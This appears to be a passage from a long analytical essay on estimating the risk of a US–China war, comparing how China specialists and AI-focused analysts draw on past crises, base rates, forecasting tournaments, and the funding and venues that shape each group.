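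Both governments mostly kept their aims limited. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, for example, Washington wanted its crew and aircraft back, and Beijing wanted an expression of regret. Chinese officials sum up their approach with a Mao-era maxim, "on just grounds, to our advantage, and with restraint". Chinese scholars quoted by Swaine say that in practice this means protesting loudly, demanding an apology, accepting a compromise and then presenting it at home as a success. The Belgrade embassy bombing and the EP-3 collision both roughly followed this pattern.

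Communication was much worse. Swaine found that China left repeated White House calls unanswered in some crises, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that Beijing suspended crisis channels in 1995–96 and again after the Belgrade embassy bombing and the EP-3 collision. One reason is that China's leaders may have to agree among themselves before anyone can answer. Another is that many Chinese officials think American talk of crisis management is a way to make US patrols near China safer, and they would rather discuss stopping the patrols. Americans tend to see crisis calls as a safety measure, while Beijing often treats answering them as a favour it can withhold. After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore.

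These silences did little damage, partly because the dangerous event was usually over before anyone called. When Austin called, the US had already shot down the balloon. In 2001 the damaged plane had already landed, so both sides had time to argue for days.

The political scientist Jost argues in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* that China miscalculates more when its security agencies don't share information with each other or pass it up to the leaders. The EP-3 collision is one of his cases.

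The record does not reassure Swaine, who considers existing arrangements for a future crisis grossly inadequate because they mostly deal with encounters between ships and aircraft and do little to prepare the leaders who would make the decisions. He has also taken part in many simulated crises with Chinese and American players. In one, the Americans moved an aircraft carrier away to reduce tension, but the Chinese thought they were taking it out of missile range to prepare an attack. In another, a collision between a Philippine and a Chinese vessel grew into an armed conflict that drew in the United States. Players may escalate more readily than real leaders, but the carrier misunderstanding is plausible in real life.

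### How much seven cases can show

The simplest way to use the record is to assume that each crisis had the same chance of war. If that chance were 35%, seven crises in a row would pass without a war only about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05), so the record rules out rates above about 35% at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule of succession gives a single best guess by adding one to the number of wars and two to the number of crises, then dividing. Seven crises without a war give 1/9, or about 11%. Adding Korea as an eighth case, and counting it as a war, gives 2/10, or 20%.

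Other ways of counting are just as defensible. Swaine lists nine major crises since 1949. He includes Korea and Vietnam, treats 1995–96 as two crises, and adds October 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the presidential election. He leaves out Pelosi's visit and the balloon. He counts two of the nine as direct military conflicts, though he also writes that the United States averted a direct conflict with China in Vietnam.

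| Crises counted | Wars | Rule of succession | Highest rate the record allows (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven crises | 0 | 11% | 35% |
| Only the four over Taiwan | 0 | 17% | 53% |
| The seven and Korea | 1 | 20% | 47% |
| Swaine's nine, with Korea as the only war | 1 | 18% | 43% |
| Swaine's nine, with Korea and Vietnam as wars | 2 | 27% | 55% |

These are chances per crisis, so the risk over a decade also depends on how many crises there are. The United States and China had three between 2020 and 2023. After seven peaceful crises, the rule of succession gives a 27% chance of at least one war in the next three. Cole's ten-year figure is 10%, so Cole must either expect fewer crises or have other reasons to think war unlikely.

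Cole has other reasons, which the rule of succession leaves out. The rule assumes that any rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which means starting with a guess of 50%. Hardly anyone would guess that about two nuclear powers. Suppose Cole instead starts at 5%, with the confidence of someone who has seen one war in 20 comparable crises. Seven more crises without a war would lower the estimate to one in 27, or about 3.7%. Cole's answer therefore depends much more on the starting estimate than on the seven crises.

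The record is good evidence that US–China crises don't usually lead to war. If half of them did, seven peaceful crises in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. But seven crises are too few to distinguish among the rates that people actually argue about. Seven crises without a war would happen about 70% of the time if the rate were 5%, about 48% if it were 10%, and about 21% if it were 20%.

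It's also wrong to assign every crisis the same chance of war. Swaine thinks only the run-up to the fighting in Korea carried a high likelihood of major war. The balloon and embassy bombing crises probably never came close to war, so their peaceful endings are weak evidence about a crisis in which one side seriously considers attacking. China was much weaker for most of this period. In 1958 it had no nuclear weapons, and in 1996 it could not have stopped American carriers. A country that expects to lose has a strong reason to keep its aims limited, and Chinese leaders now have less reason to expect to lose.

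The choice of cases skews estimates of how often crises become wars, in both directions. Korea is easy to leave off the list because people remember it as a war rather than a crisis, and omitting it makes the rate look lower. But minor confrontations that ended quietly also get left out, and including them would lower the rate.

### Whether an AI crisis belongs on the list

In spring 2026 a false intelligence report, produced with the help of AI, nearly caused a confrontation at sea. *US military AI blunder*, a Hindustan Times article relaying a CNN investigation, reports that an analyst at the US special operations command for the Pacific used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up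 the finding as a standard report, and the military treated it as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation.

One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war", as The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes. That is probably an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none, and Beijing was furious, but the dispute went no further. However, China had agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding during the Iran war would have been more dangerous. The 2026 case resembles past crises except that the mistake came from AI.

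A crisis over an AI system itself would be less familiar. It would probably differ from the earlier ones in five ways.

In the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 plane collision, everyone knew whose aircraft were involved, and the two governments argued about intent and blame. After a cyberattack by AI agents, investigators might not know which country the agents came from. They might also mistake cyber spying for preparation to attack, which would be especially dangerous because, according to Swaine, some Chinese military writing suggests that an opponent's preparations for a strike can count as the first strike. Uncertainty can also help leaders who want to back down. Chinese leaders could not ignore an American plane on Hainan, but they could keep quiet about an intrusion that only their investigators knew about.

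A crisis caused by a company would be new, but governments have dealt before with third parties they couldn't fully control. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek used the offshore islands for spying and raids on the mainland, and he refused to give them up when Eisenhower wanted a smaller garrison there. Washington could shut down an American company's AI agents more easily than it could move Chiang's army. Beijing might still blame Washington, because both sides in Swaine's simulations tended to assume that the other's uncoordinated actions were part of a plan. It would also be harder to give Beijing the apology it usually demands, since one from a chief executive might not be enough and a president might not want to apologise for a company.

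A crisis involving AI agents could move faster than past ones. The 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis lasted months and the EP-3 dispute 11 days, but AI agents could still be spreading through a network while officials were looking for someone to call. An unanswered call did little harm in 2023 but could be harmful in such a crisis. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 would help only if somebody in Beijing was allowed to answer it quickly.

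A crisis caused by an AI company's mistake should be easier to settle because no land would be at stake. Swaine writes that Chinese leaders find it hardest to limit their aims when a crisis touches territorial integrity, because the Party's legitimacy depends on it. The company's mistake wouldn't raise that problem unless the intrusion looked to Chinese leaders like an attempt to undermine the Party's rule.

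Fear of permanent loss matters most for the risk of war. In the seven crises, a government that backed down could try again later. If leaders thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead through AI, they might believe they would not get another chance.

Earlier crises did involve some fear of lasting loss. Mao shelled Jinmen in 1954 to prevent a treaty that would put Taiwan under American protection, but he did not go to war when that failed. Losing the chance to take Taiwan was a disappointment, while Beijing saw the war in Korea as a threat to the regime's survival. Swaine found that China was most likely to escalate suddenly when its leaders thought their survival was in danger. He also notes that they showed less restraint when they saw an opportunity closing, as in February 1979, when China invaded Vietnam weeks after Vietnamese troops took the Cambodian capital.

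### How the two groups would answer

A China specialist can reasonably say that most AI crises would be like the seven past crises. Accidents, thefts and break-ins by AI agents would lead to protests and negotiations, and both governments have practice at those. China specialists are also starting to study AI crises. Ryan Hass of Brookings and Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, both experts on American policy toward China, were due to join *Digital Flashpoint*, an October 2025 Hoover Institution panel on AI in future US–China crises.

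An AI-focused analyst would reply that this is the wrong comparison for the crisis they worry about. If a government believed its rival was months from AGI, the closest case would be Korea, where one side thought its survival was at stake and the other didn't believe it. Miles Brundage also argues, in discussing flash wars, that AI could take away the time leaders had in every crisis on the list. On this view, seven peaceful outcomes are weak evidence about a crisis in which waiting looks more dangerous than fighting.

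Both replies are right about different crises, so the disagreement is mostly about which kind is more likely. Suppose Ames and Cole both give an ordinary AI incident a 3% chance of leading to war, and keep their earlier figures for how likely leaders are to believe that AGI is near and decisive, and how likely war is if they do. For a crisis at the end of the decade, Ames's figures of 30% and 20% give an overall chance of war of 8.1% (0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 20%). Cole's 2% and 5% give about 3%. If Cole accepted Ames's 20%, Cole's estimate would rise only to 3.3%. Most of the gap comes from whether leaders would see the crisis as their last chance, and we can't tell that from the history of the seven crises.

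The record suggests that a crisis can end peacefully and still make the next one worse. American nuclear threats in the 1950s almost certainly sped up China's nuclear weapons programme, according to Swaine, and many analysts think the arrival of American carriers in 1996 spurred the military buildup that now threatens Taiwan. If an AI incident similarly humiliated Beijing, Chinese leaders might settle it within weeks and then decide never to be behind in AI again. That would bring them closer to the beliefs that make a preventive war conceivable, even though both governments had handled the incident well.

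## Do security experts underrate technological shocks?

China specialists judge the risk of war largely from how governments have behaved before. AI-focused analysts can object that leaders understood the technologies involved in past crises and attacks on nuclear programmes, while AGI has no precedent. On this argument, security experts give a new technology little weight until it arrives, and then have too little time to adjust.

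The objection is that security experts underrate both how fast AI will advance and how strongly governments will react to it. The evidence on AI progress is fairly strong, but the evidence on government reactions is much thinner, and some of it counts against the AI-focused side.

### The atomic bomb

In spring 1945 President Truman's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, told him "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. The first test succeeded that July. Leahy knew explosives, but his career had not prepared him for a bomb that drew its energy from splitting atoms.

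American officials misjudged how long the United States would be the only country with an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build one. On 20 September 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb three weeks earlier.

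Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who oversaw wartime research for the government, made a much better forecast. In 1944 they told the secretary of war that any nation with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. AI-focused analysts see themselves in a similar position because they know the technology better than generals and intelligence officers do. But in December 1945 Bush told senators that nobody would build an intercontinental missile for an atomic warhead for a very long time, and the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957.

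People remember stories like Leahy's partly because the official was wrong, and few remember the officials who correctly dismissed inventions that failed. Officials have also overestimated technological threats, as they did with the missile gap.

### How governments reacted to the bomb

After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. He did not attack the United States, and the American monopoly did not stop him from blockading West Berlin in 1948. When the Soviet test surprised Washington in 1949, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb. His advisers then drafted NSC-68, a strategy paper that called for a large military buildup and rejected preventive war.

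Some Americans wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", but the administration disowned the speech. Someone who badly underrated Soviet science in 1949 could still have correctly predicted that Washington would respond to the first Soviet atomic test by building more weapons.

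The atomic bomb made the world more dangerous. Many historians think having it made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) says the arms race led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy put the chance of war at "1 in 3 to even". In both cases the new weapon made a dispute over a particular place more dangerous, and many China specialists would expect AI to do the same to the dispute over Taiwan.

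An AI-focused analyst can reply that the atomic case was easier for the country that was behind. Stalin had good reason to think he could build a bomb within a few years, and he did. If AI speeds up its own development, a country that is behind may have no hope of catching up.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity. Some were specialists in the subjects they forecast, and others were superforecasters, most of whom had earned that label by predicting world politics. By 2025 the Institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions.

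Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the specialists had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual results a 24.6% chance on average and the superforecasters 9.7%.

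The people with the best record of forecasting world politics were the most surprised by AI. The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a little under 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four benchmarks gives about 65 to 1, but that treats them as independent, when all four mostly reflect language models improving faster than expected. The combined evidence is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

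The tournament doesn't show that experts underrate new technology in general, because both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists. The specialists expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

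### The expert panel

The Institute has since set up a larger panel that answers questions about AI every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

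Policy specialists did not forecast slower AI progress than computer scientists, as they should have if working on policy made people underrate AI. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the professions were small and rarely statistically significant. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 97 think-tank researchers. But all the respondents had agreed to answer questions about AI every month, so these policy specialists may know more about it than a typical specialist on the Taiwan Strait.

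The Forecasting Research Institute judged that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress, partly because of a result on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a late 2025 survey, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

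As a commenter on the Institute's post points out, that benchmark had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and the best earlier models had already solved three between them. Stronger evidence came in September 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study had expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers by 2030.

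The panel's broadest question about AI progress is harder to interpret. It asked respondents to forecast which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid, the panel would say in 2030 had come closest to reality. On average, they gave the rapid scenario 23%. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects to offering only these three, because somebody who expected even less progress than the slow scenario described still had to choose one of them. The Institute later reworded its report because the 23% is a forecast of what the panel will say, which is not quite the same as a probability of rapid progress.

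The panel has been moving toward faster forecasts. In April and May 2026 it predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, which runs this benchmark, put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups also expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had shifted more.

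### Forecasts that were too high

People who expect AGI soon have made their own mistakes. In one survey, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that they were close on most benchmarks but much less accurate about how people would respond to AI. AI companies earned about twice as much as the forecasters expected, and the forecasters overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three.

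Kokotajlo and colleagues also graded their own scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, although most of the events they described happened roughly on time. If that pace continued, with some allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, their model would put the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That is an extrapolation, and two of them give later median dates, 2029 and the early 2030s, for fully automated coding alone.

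| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Panel in Forecasting Research Institute | 14% | At least 33% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks, end of 2025 | Survey in Epoch AI | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey in Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Survey in Epoch AI | 88% | 80.9% |
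| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | AI Futures Project | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey in Epoch AI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | Survey in Epoch AI | 2% | 0.6% |
| Lead of the top American AI company over its rivals, late 2025 | AI Futures Project | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

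Two of the forecasts that were too high were for scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that turned out to be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could honestly pass those problems, the highest fair score would be about 84%, which is lower than both forecasts. These two errors are therefore weak evidence about how fast AI was improving.

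The last row matters more for the risk of war. AI 2027 had the leading American company several months ahead of the others, but the actual race was closer. This row compares American companies, so it does not measure the gap between the United States and China. But if American labs can't get far ahead of each other, one country is less likely to get far enough ahead to frighten the other into an attack.

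AI companies have made even bolder forecasts. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance under a more precise definition. Redwood is an AI safety group, so even some people who expect AI to change the world share the doubts a security expert might have about company forecasts.

### Military revolutions that disappointed

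Security experts have also seen many new technologies change war less than predicted. In the late 1930s British planners feared that German bombers would kill about 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, and the country went on fighting. In the 1990s Admiral William Owens, then the second most senior American officer, thought networks of sensors would soon let commanders see almost everything on a battlefield 200 miles wide. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, but then fought for years against insurgents whom sensors often could not distinguish from civilians.

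Armies, like the economies Ding studied, take a long time to learn how to use an invention. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916. In 1940 the French army had plenty of good tanks, but the Germans had learned to combine theirs with aircraft and radio, and France fell in six weeks.

These cases give good reason to doubt a forecast that AI will transform war within two or three years, but the atomic bomb shows that the delay between a discovery and its military use can be short. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later. A government that believed its survival depended on a technology moved much faster than armies usually do. AI is also mostly software, and the American military was already using it to choose targets in Iran in 2026.

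The fear of bombers also affected policy before anyone knew it was exaggerated. In 1938, Britain's leaders gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia partly because they thought German bombers could destroy their cities. This is a reason to doubt that leaders who overrate a technology will necessarily attack. The case is not a close parallel for AGI, because Germany already had its bombers, and a preventive war aims to stop a rival before it has the weapon.

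### How the security establishment has changed

The charge that security experts ignore AGI was more accurate a few years ago than it is now. RAND, whose researchers helped invent nuclear strategy during the Cold War, has a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which helped commission the volume that Mitre and colleagues edited.

In their *Foreign Affairs* article *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025), both at RAND, point out that policymakers could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions of what followed. They want Washington to prepare for disruptive AI whether its leaders are optimistic or sceptical about the technology. None of their three examples was a technological shock. Officials seem to plan badly for extreme outcomes of any kind, so underrating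 AI may be one example of this.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) has also begun paying more attention to AI. Its *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* forecast that, if the trend held, AI would be able to complete projects that take a person a week by the end of 2026. Between April and June 2026, CFR surveyed its members and partner institutes about AI and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 73% of those who described their knowledge were familiar with international relations, but only 39% were familiar with AI's technical side.

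The respondents thought that AI in military systems made war between great powers more likely, through loss of control over autonomous weapons, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions that lead to mistakes. A crisis could go wrong in any of these ways even if no leader believed that AGI would decide the rivalry. The respondents were mostly North American, and many were retired or close to it, so their views may not represent those of China specialists.

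Foreign-policy experts split by age over whether a few countries and companies would control the most advanced AI in 2035. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected this, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older. Brandt and Segal suggest in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that the split reflects two views of the technology. If better AI keeps requiring more computing power, few countries and companies will be able to afford to build it, but a breakthrough could make it cheap enough for dozens. Older experts are more likely to expect such a breakthrough, so they have less reason to expect a monopoly that countries might fight over.

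### Being right about AI and being right about war

Accuracy in forecasting AI is not much help in deciding whose estimate of war risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 graded short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on catastrophic risk, although the organisers had hoped it would show which participants to believe about long-run dangers. People who did well on those questions held about the same range of views as people who did badly. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and may be more informative.

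In the survey for 2025, AI-focused forecasters expected much more public alarm about the technology than there was. This is a small hint that they can overestimate how strongly people will react to AI. The attitudes of American voters are poor evidence about how Xi or an American president would react, but this is the kind of error that China specialists accuse the forecasters of making.

Security scholars Burdette, Demelash and Mueller have all studied AGI closely and still think a war over it is unlikely, so ignorance of AI can't explain their views. They could be wrong because they were trained on nuclear history. But an AI-focused analyst who disagrees with them needs an argument about how governments would behave, and AI benchmark results don't provide one.

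Faster AI progress does make the Institute's panel more worried about other risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. These figures can't be compared directly with an estimate of US–China war because they also cover other catastrophes, such as an AI-designed disease. They do show that experts can respond to news about AI progress when they think the danger follows from the technology itself.

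Regional specialists can also misjudge what leaders will do. Many Russia experts doubted until the last days that Vladimir Putin would launch a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some AI-focused people did better. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power behind AI, says he belonged to a group of forecasters who predicted it. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting platform, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. These are real credentials in geopolitics, but they come largely from questions that are settled within a year or two, and nobody has a record of forecasting wars over AGI.

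AI may soon make its own forecasts about such wars. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that AI could not match the best people on political questions now thinks it is close. He thinks its main advantage is speed, which lets it base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis. That would help a great deal in forecasting Taiwan's elections or Chinese military exercises, and least in forecasting the effects of a technology that has no history.

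The lack of precedent should make both sides less certain, and a little doubt can raise the estimated risk more than one might expect. Suppose Cole allows a one in four chance of being wrong about leaders, and that Ames's figures are right in that case, with 50% for what they would believe and 20% for whether they would attack. Cole's estimate of the total risk of war then rises from 10.1% to 10.5%. Accepting only Ames's AGI date, as in the first worked example, gives 10.3%. Making both changes raises it to about 11.6%, because almost all of the added risk comes from the case in which AGI arrives soon and Cole has misjudged the leaders.

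## How training, funding and venues keep the two groups apart

AI-focused analysts and China specialists rarely work together because they study different material in training, write for different readers and have different funders. If they worked together more, they could correct some of each other's mistakes.

### Two careers

A China specialist usually starts with the language. The US State Department gives its diplomats about 88 weeks of full-time classes to reach a professional level in Mandarin. The specialist then spends years reading Party documents, interviewing officials and perhaps living in Beijing or Taipei. An AI-focused analyst is more likely to start in computer science, economics or philosophy, and can move from a university course to a policy fellowship or an AI company within a year or two. The analyst's evidence is mostly in English and consists of new models, test scores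 and what companies say about their plans.

Some members of both groups also have secret evidence. Staff at AI companies can use a model months before the public does, and intelligence officers read intercepts that no academic will see. These insiders may think, perhaps rightly, that outsiders would agree with them if they saw the same evidence.

AI-focused analysts often publish on forums and in newsletters within days. China specialists rely more on think-tank reports, testimony to Congress and academic journals, which are slow for a subject like AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) appeared in a journal in 2025, but the study it reports ended in May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, had released the results earlier.

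AI-focused analysts like to give probabilities, while many China specialists write for officials, who want reasons. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, said policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers and easier to rely on an analyst who explains what drives events. American intelligence agencies experimented with forecasting systems that produced accurate predictions, but didn't build them into their reports. Analysts had little to gain from a good forecast and could look bad after a wrong one. This may be one reason China specialists rarely publish a figure for the risk of war.

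### Who pays

Mitre and colleagues name the donors behind RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which helped commission their volume. The money came from RAND's own income and from gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others. Several of these donors also pay for research on whether AI could destroy humanity. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

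China studies has a wider range of funders. Universities pay most academics, and the federal government has supported language teaching since the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Foundations such as Henry Luce and Ford have paid for research, and the Pentagon commissions studies of the PLA. Brookings, CSIS and CNAS have all taken money from Taiwan's representative office in Washington, and arms manufacturers support several think tanks that write about Taiwan.

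Donors in both fields therefore tend to care about the danger they pay people to study. That is a reason to check the findings, but it doesn't show that the money produced them. In his chapter, Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence, even though the AI donors helped to fund the volume it appeared in.

Funding probably has more effect on who gets asked. The volume is about a race between the United States and China, and its editors wanted to strengthen ties between "intellectual communities", but none of its six authors is mainly a China specialist. Five are scholars of international security and one is an AI policy researcher. CSIS's survey of China experts did not include a question about AI.

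### A mistake from each side

Writing about AI often treats "China" as one actor with one plan. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, announced a very large language model called Wu Dao 2.0. Many Western observers took this one institute's announcement as a sign that China was surging ahead. Two years later, Ding pointed out in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that nobody had released a paper or a public version of the model, and that people had stopped talking about it.

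Ding argued in 2018 that ministries, local governments and companies in China pull AI policy in different directions. This is easy to miss. In 2023, for example, Beijing gave its science ministry a stronger role in guiding research, which looks like centralisation, but it also took away the ministry's control over large research grants, which may have given scientists more say.

The mistake of treating China as one actor matters more for judging its progress than for judging its decisions about war. A few people around Xi would decide whether to attack, so it is reasonable to treat the country as one actor in that decision. But doing so is a poor way to judge whether they would know about a breakthrough in time to react.

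China specialists have the opposite problem, in that they judge AI by old systems. Ding follows the technology more closely than most of them, but even the evidence he gave in the same interview soon went out of date. In June 2023 he relied on a review of 26 large language models built between 2020 and 2022. He had found no Chinese model trained with human feedback, the technique that had made ChatGPT much more useful than its predecessors, though he said he might have missed something. He also thought that Chinese AI companies could not benefit from open-source methods as American ones did. By 2026 Chinese companies were giving away models that developers around the world used.

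Old evidence of this kind can make an estimate of war risk too high as well as too low. Someone who still thought China was two years behind might conclude that its leaders had no hope of catching up, which is when preventive war is most tempting.

### Whether specialists rate their own danger higher

The best evidence on this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of several disasters by 2100. It ran from June to October, according to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger described four stages, in which participants forecast alone, worked in teams of their own kind, joined mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' conclusions. They also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words.

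"Catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The table combines Karger's figures with those in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

| Danger by 2100 | Specialists in that field | Superforecasters | Specialists' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
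| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same | 1 |

Specialists gave higher figures for every danger that people might cause, but the two groups agreed about natural causes. Karger thinks this agreement shows that specialists don't simply exaggerate every rare risk. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups had a base rate to start from, but the groups disagreed about events that had never happened.

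The table doesn't prove that specialists exaggerate, since they may give higher figures because they know more. It also compares specialists with generalists. The most relevant comparison here would be how AI specialists and China specialists rate the dangers the other group studies, but the organisers recruited experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate and long-run risks in general, with no category for China. Participants who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about nuclear war and disease, so part of the difference comes from how much people worry in general.

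Estimates of low probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less affected, but nobody has tested this.

A later survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, found a larger gap on nuclear war. Experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at about 5%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Among likely flashpoints, the experts put the United States and China at 13%, behind the Korean peninsula at 20%, India and Pakistan at 19%, and Israel and Iran at 14%. These experts, chosen for their general knowledge of nuclear weapons, ranked the US–China danger lower than readers of either literature might expect.

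If specialists do exaggerate, estimates of the risk over Taiwan need correcting as well as those over AI. As a rough illustration, a generalist might divide Ames's 6% risk of war over AGI by six, the multiple for AI catastrophe, and Cole's 10% risk of war over Taiwan by two, the multiple for nuclear catastrophe. The generalist's total would be about 6%, well below either analyst's total. That figure shouldn't be adopted as an estimate, because the multiples come from questions about other events and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. But Cole's 10% may also be too high, so it shouldn't be treated as a neutral starting point to which only the AI-focused analyst adds risk.

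### How little discussion changed

The tournament's organisers paid prizes for persuasive arguments, but few participants changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check a forecast for decades. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was, an easy mistake for someone who mostly talks to people with similar views.

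Weak debate may explain some of the result. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, wrote that the organisers spread discussion over 59 questions and that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many other superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

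The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and one subject, AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

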